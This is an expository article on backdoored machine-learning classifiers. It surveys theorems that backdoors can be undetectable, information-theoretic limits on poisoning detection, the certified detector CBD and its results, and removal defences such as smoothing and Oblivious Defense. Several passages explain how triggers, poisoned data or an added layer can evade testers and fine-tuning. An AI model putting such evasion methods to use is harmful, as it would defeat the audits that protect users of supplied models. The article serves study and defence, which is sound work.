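### A classifier that only looks robust

The first theorem would apply even to a training method that always produced robust classifiers, in which no small change to an input flips its label. A dishonest company could instead supply a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and a tester with query access couldn't tell it from a robust one.

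Running PGD with the full weights wouldn't find those examples either. The original classifier has no adversarial examples, so any found in the backdoored version would lead to an input that the two classify differently. No efficient search can find such an input without the key. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a classifier from an untrusted source is robust.

If a program that certifies robustness can't distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones, it would have to reject nearly all the honestly trained ones to avoid certifying the backdoored ones.

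The key matters less in the networks with cosine features. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an outsider can efficiently find even smaller changes without it, although Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the key allows much smaller changes than an ordinary adversarial attack needs. Honestly trained networks of this kind must have similar weaknesses, because otherwise a tester could detect the backdoor by searching for them. The tampering is still undetectable, but it lets the attacker do little that a single-input attack couldn't already do.

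### Can the data reveal an unknown attack?

The theorems from 2022 limit what a tester can compute. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether even a detector with unlimited computing time would have enough information to find a backdoor.

In their setting, clean training examples come from a distribution P₀. An attacker may replace a share γ of them with examples from another distribution, P_b, so that the training data follow

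P₁ = γ P_b + (1 − γ) P₀

The detector must decide whether a network's training data came from P₀ or P₁. Half the cases are poisoned, so random guessing is wrong half the time. A universal detector must keep its error rate at or below some α < 1/2 for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b. Allowed pairs have a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they never produce the same example.

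Pichler's group compare four detectors, each of which could do anything the one before it can:

| Detector | What it knows |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained network and some clean examples |
| Type 1 | The training data and some clean examples |
| Type 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution |
| Type 3 | The training data, the clean distribution and the attacker's distribution |

If there are infinitely many possible training examples, some attacker can reduce any detector of the first three types to guessing. If there are only |X| possible examples, the size N of the training set must satisfy

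N ≥ ½ ln 2α + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1 / 2α) )

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, but it has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements with about two million possible entries, the minimum is about 60. Giving the detector more clean examples doesn't change these limits.

Poisoned images can be hard to detect even when their distribution is very different from that of clean images. Suppose clean images are drawn uniformly from all possible images, while the attacker draws uniformly from a secret random subset containing one in every thousand. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, out of a maximum of 1, yet each poisoned image on its own looks just like a clean one. The only clue is that poisoned images repeat more often, but there are so many possible images that a realistic training set would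 contain no repeats.

In this case, the attacker's images contain no trigger, and the definition doesn't require the trained network to respond to one. The theorem therefore rules out a single detector that works for every kind of tampered data, but it doesn't prove that a working trigger in a photograph classifier can always escape detection.

In another example from the paper, the poisoning does change the classifier's boundary. The data are 150 points in a plane, and the detector checks how they are spread along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows that direction can move and relabel about half of the points without changing the spread. The detector found nothing unusual (p = 0.24). A detector that used another direction might have caught the attack.

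Pichler and colleagues conclude that detection requires some assumption about the attack or the data. They also prove that detection can work when the set of possible examples is small. With ten possible examples, 10% poisoning and the same β, their formula guarantees an error rate of at most 10% once there are about 27,000 training examples, if the detector is given the clean distribution.

Their setting also connects backdoor detection to out-of-distribution detection, because a Type 1 detector has to decide whether a whole training set comes from the same distribution as its clean examples. Out-of-distribution detection is learnable for a family of distributions if one learning method, given enough clean examples, comes as close as desired to the best possible detector for every pair of distributions in the family. Pichler's group prove that if such detection is learnable for whole training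 sets, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows the attacker's distribution. An auditor who has only the finished network can't use this result, because it requires access to the training data.

### A detector with a guarantee

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, obtain a guarantee by restricting the triggers. It covers those that change an image only slightly and still work when noise is added to the image. Their detector works as follows:

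1. Take one clean image from each class and make 1,024 noisy copies of each.
2. For each image, record the share of copies that the network assigns to each class. Average these shares over the images.
3. Use the largest average as the network's score.
4. Train a set of clean "shadow" networks of the same design on a small collection of clean images, and compute their scores.
5. Flag the suspect network if its score is high enough compared with theirs, typically at a significance level of 5%.

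If a ten-class network gives every noisy copy the same label as the original image, the score is 0.1. A faint, noise-resistant trigger raises the score because it brings the target class's region close to every image, so more noisy copies fall inside that region.

CBD is certain to flag the network if

Δ < σ [ Φ⁻¹(1 − S) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π) ]

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any image, σ is the strength of the noise, and S is the alarm threshold set by the shadow networks. π is the lowest rate, across the images, at which the trigger still works after noise is added. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 1 and S = 0.4, CBD's guarantee covers changes up to 1.90 if π is 0.95, but only up to 0.78 if π is 0.70.

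An auditor doesn't know Δ or π for a hidden trigger, so a network that passes the test isn't certified as clean. It may contain a trigger that is too large or too sensitive to noise for the guarantee to apply.

The limit on false positives relies on the assumption that shadow networks tend to score higher than the networks under test. They should, because they train on less data, and they did on all four datasets. With many shadow networks, the limit on the false positive rate approaches the chosen 5%. To catch more backdoors, the researchers also tried treating the highest 20% of shadow scores as outliers. This raises the limit to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%.

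CBD was tested on 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks per dataset. The triggers were random patterns with a length of at most 0.75, and each worked at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Backdoors guaranteed to be caught | Backdoors caught | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

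The certified rates are the best results across a range of noise strengths and outlier settings, so they are somewhat optimistic. The first three come from the setting with the 24% limit, although the measured false positive rates were much lower.

The guarantee covered fewer of the ordinary square patches. With the same outlier setting, it applied to 15% of patch backdoors on traffic signs, 65% on house numbers and 25% on CIFAR-10. CBD still detected between 75% and 95% of these backdoors. Patches change a few pixels a lot. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing 27 of them from 0 to 1 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 5.2.

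CBD doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or targets, and it can't detect WaNet, an attack that stops working when noise is added to the input. Users can often disable WaNet by classifying many noisy copies of each input and taking the most common label. Unequal class sizes, which could mislead some other detectors, had little effect on CBD. Clean networks trained on house-number images averaged a score of 0.45 with balanced classes and 0.43 when one class had 4,400 extra images.

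### Why both results can be true

The impossibility theorems concern the worst possible attacker, while CBD's guarantee assumes that the trigger is small and resists noise. Pichler's group say a detector needs a prior assumption of this kind.

The guarantee is also consistent with the theorems about undetectable backdoors. CBD is an efficient test, so if it always flagged networks with an undetectable backdoor, it would flag honest networks almost as often and exceed its limit on false positives. Wherever that limit holds, the guarantee therefore cannot cover undetectable backdoors.

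An attacker who knows about CBD can also choose a trigger that the guarantee doesn't cover, but a larger trigger is easier to see and a more fragile one may fail on a noisy photograph. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining certified detection with training methods certified to stop a classifier from learning weak triggers. This combination might eventually cover every attack, but it requires the defender to control training.

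### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user could instead treat every supplied model as suspect and apply the same protection to all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to do this in their 2022 paper.

The company could prove that it ran the agreed training method correctly. The proof must also cover the random numbers, which the customer could supply or several independent servers could generate together. Producing the proof takes much more work than training alone. The proof also doesn't help if the customer relies on the company to design the training method.

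Brief fine-tuning by the customer might disrupt a backdoor, but it isn't guaranteed to. The paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that its outputs stay the same but fine-tuning doesn't change it. A customer would probably notice that the weights hadn't changed.

Smoothing replaces the model's output for an input with its average output over random points nearby. For models that output a number in a fixed range, this ensures that two inputs much closer together than the smoothing distance get nearly the same output. Smoothing preserves accuracy if the true answers vary smoothly. A trigger that changes the input more can still work, and increasing the smoothing distance lowers accuracy.

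*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that smoothing also fails if the attacker has made the model wrong everywhere around one chosen input, because the average is then wrong too. This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee, which ensures that nearby inputs get similar answers but not that those answers are correct.

*Oblivious Defense* instead queries the model on random inputs that may be far from the one of interest. The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three computations are correct together more than half the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives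 the correct sum.

A similar method works when the true labels are close to a linear function of n input values and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. The user picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, and extrapolates linearly from the model's answers on those two to estimate the label of the third. The user repeats this and takes the median, which removes the effect of occasional bad answers. Each random input, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary one, so the attacker can't corrupt the model's answers on most of them without making the model visibly inaccurate.

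This needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, but it greatly magnifies small errors. Guaranteeing a final error of at most δ requires a model that is usually accurate to within δ / (20n). For n = 3,072 input values and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.0000016. Other versions handle polynomial functions and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

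The method guarantees that the corrected answers will be nearly the same as those of a clean model that the user would trust, whether or not the supplied model has a backdoor. This requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the user can check with random labelled examples. The true labels must also follow one of these simple forms. Photograph labels aren't known to follow one, so the method can't yet guarantee the removal of a backdoor from an image classifier.
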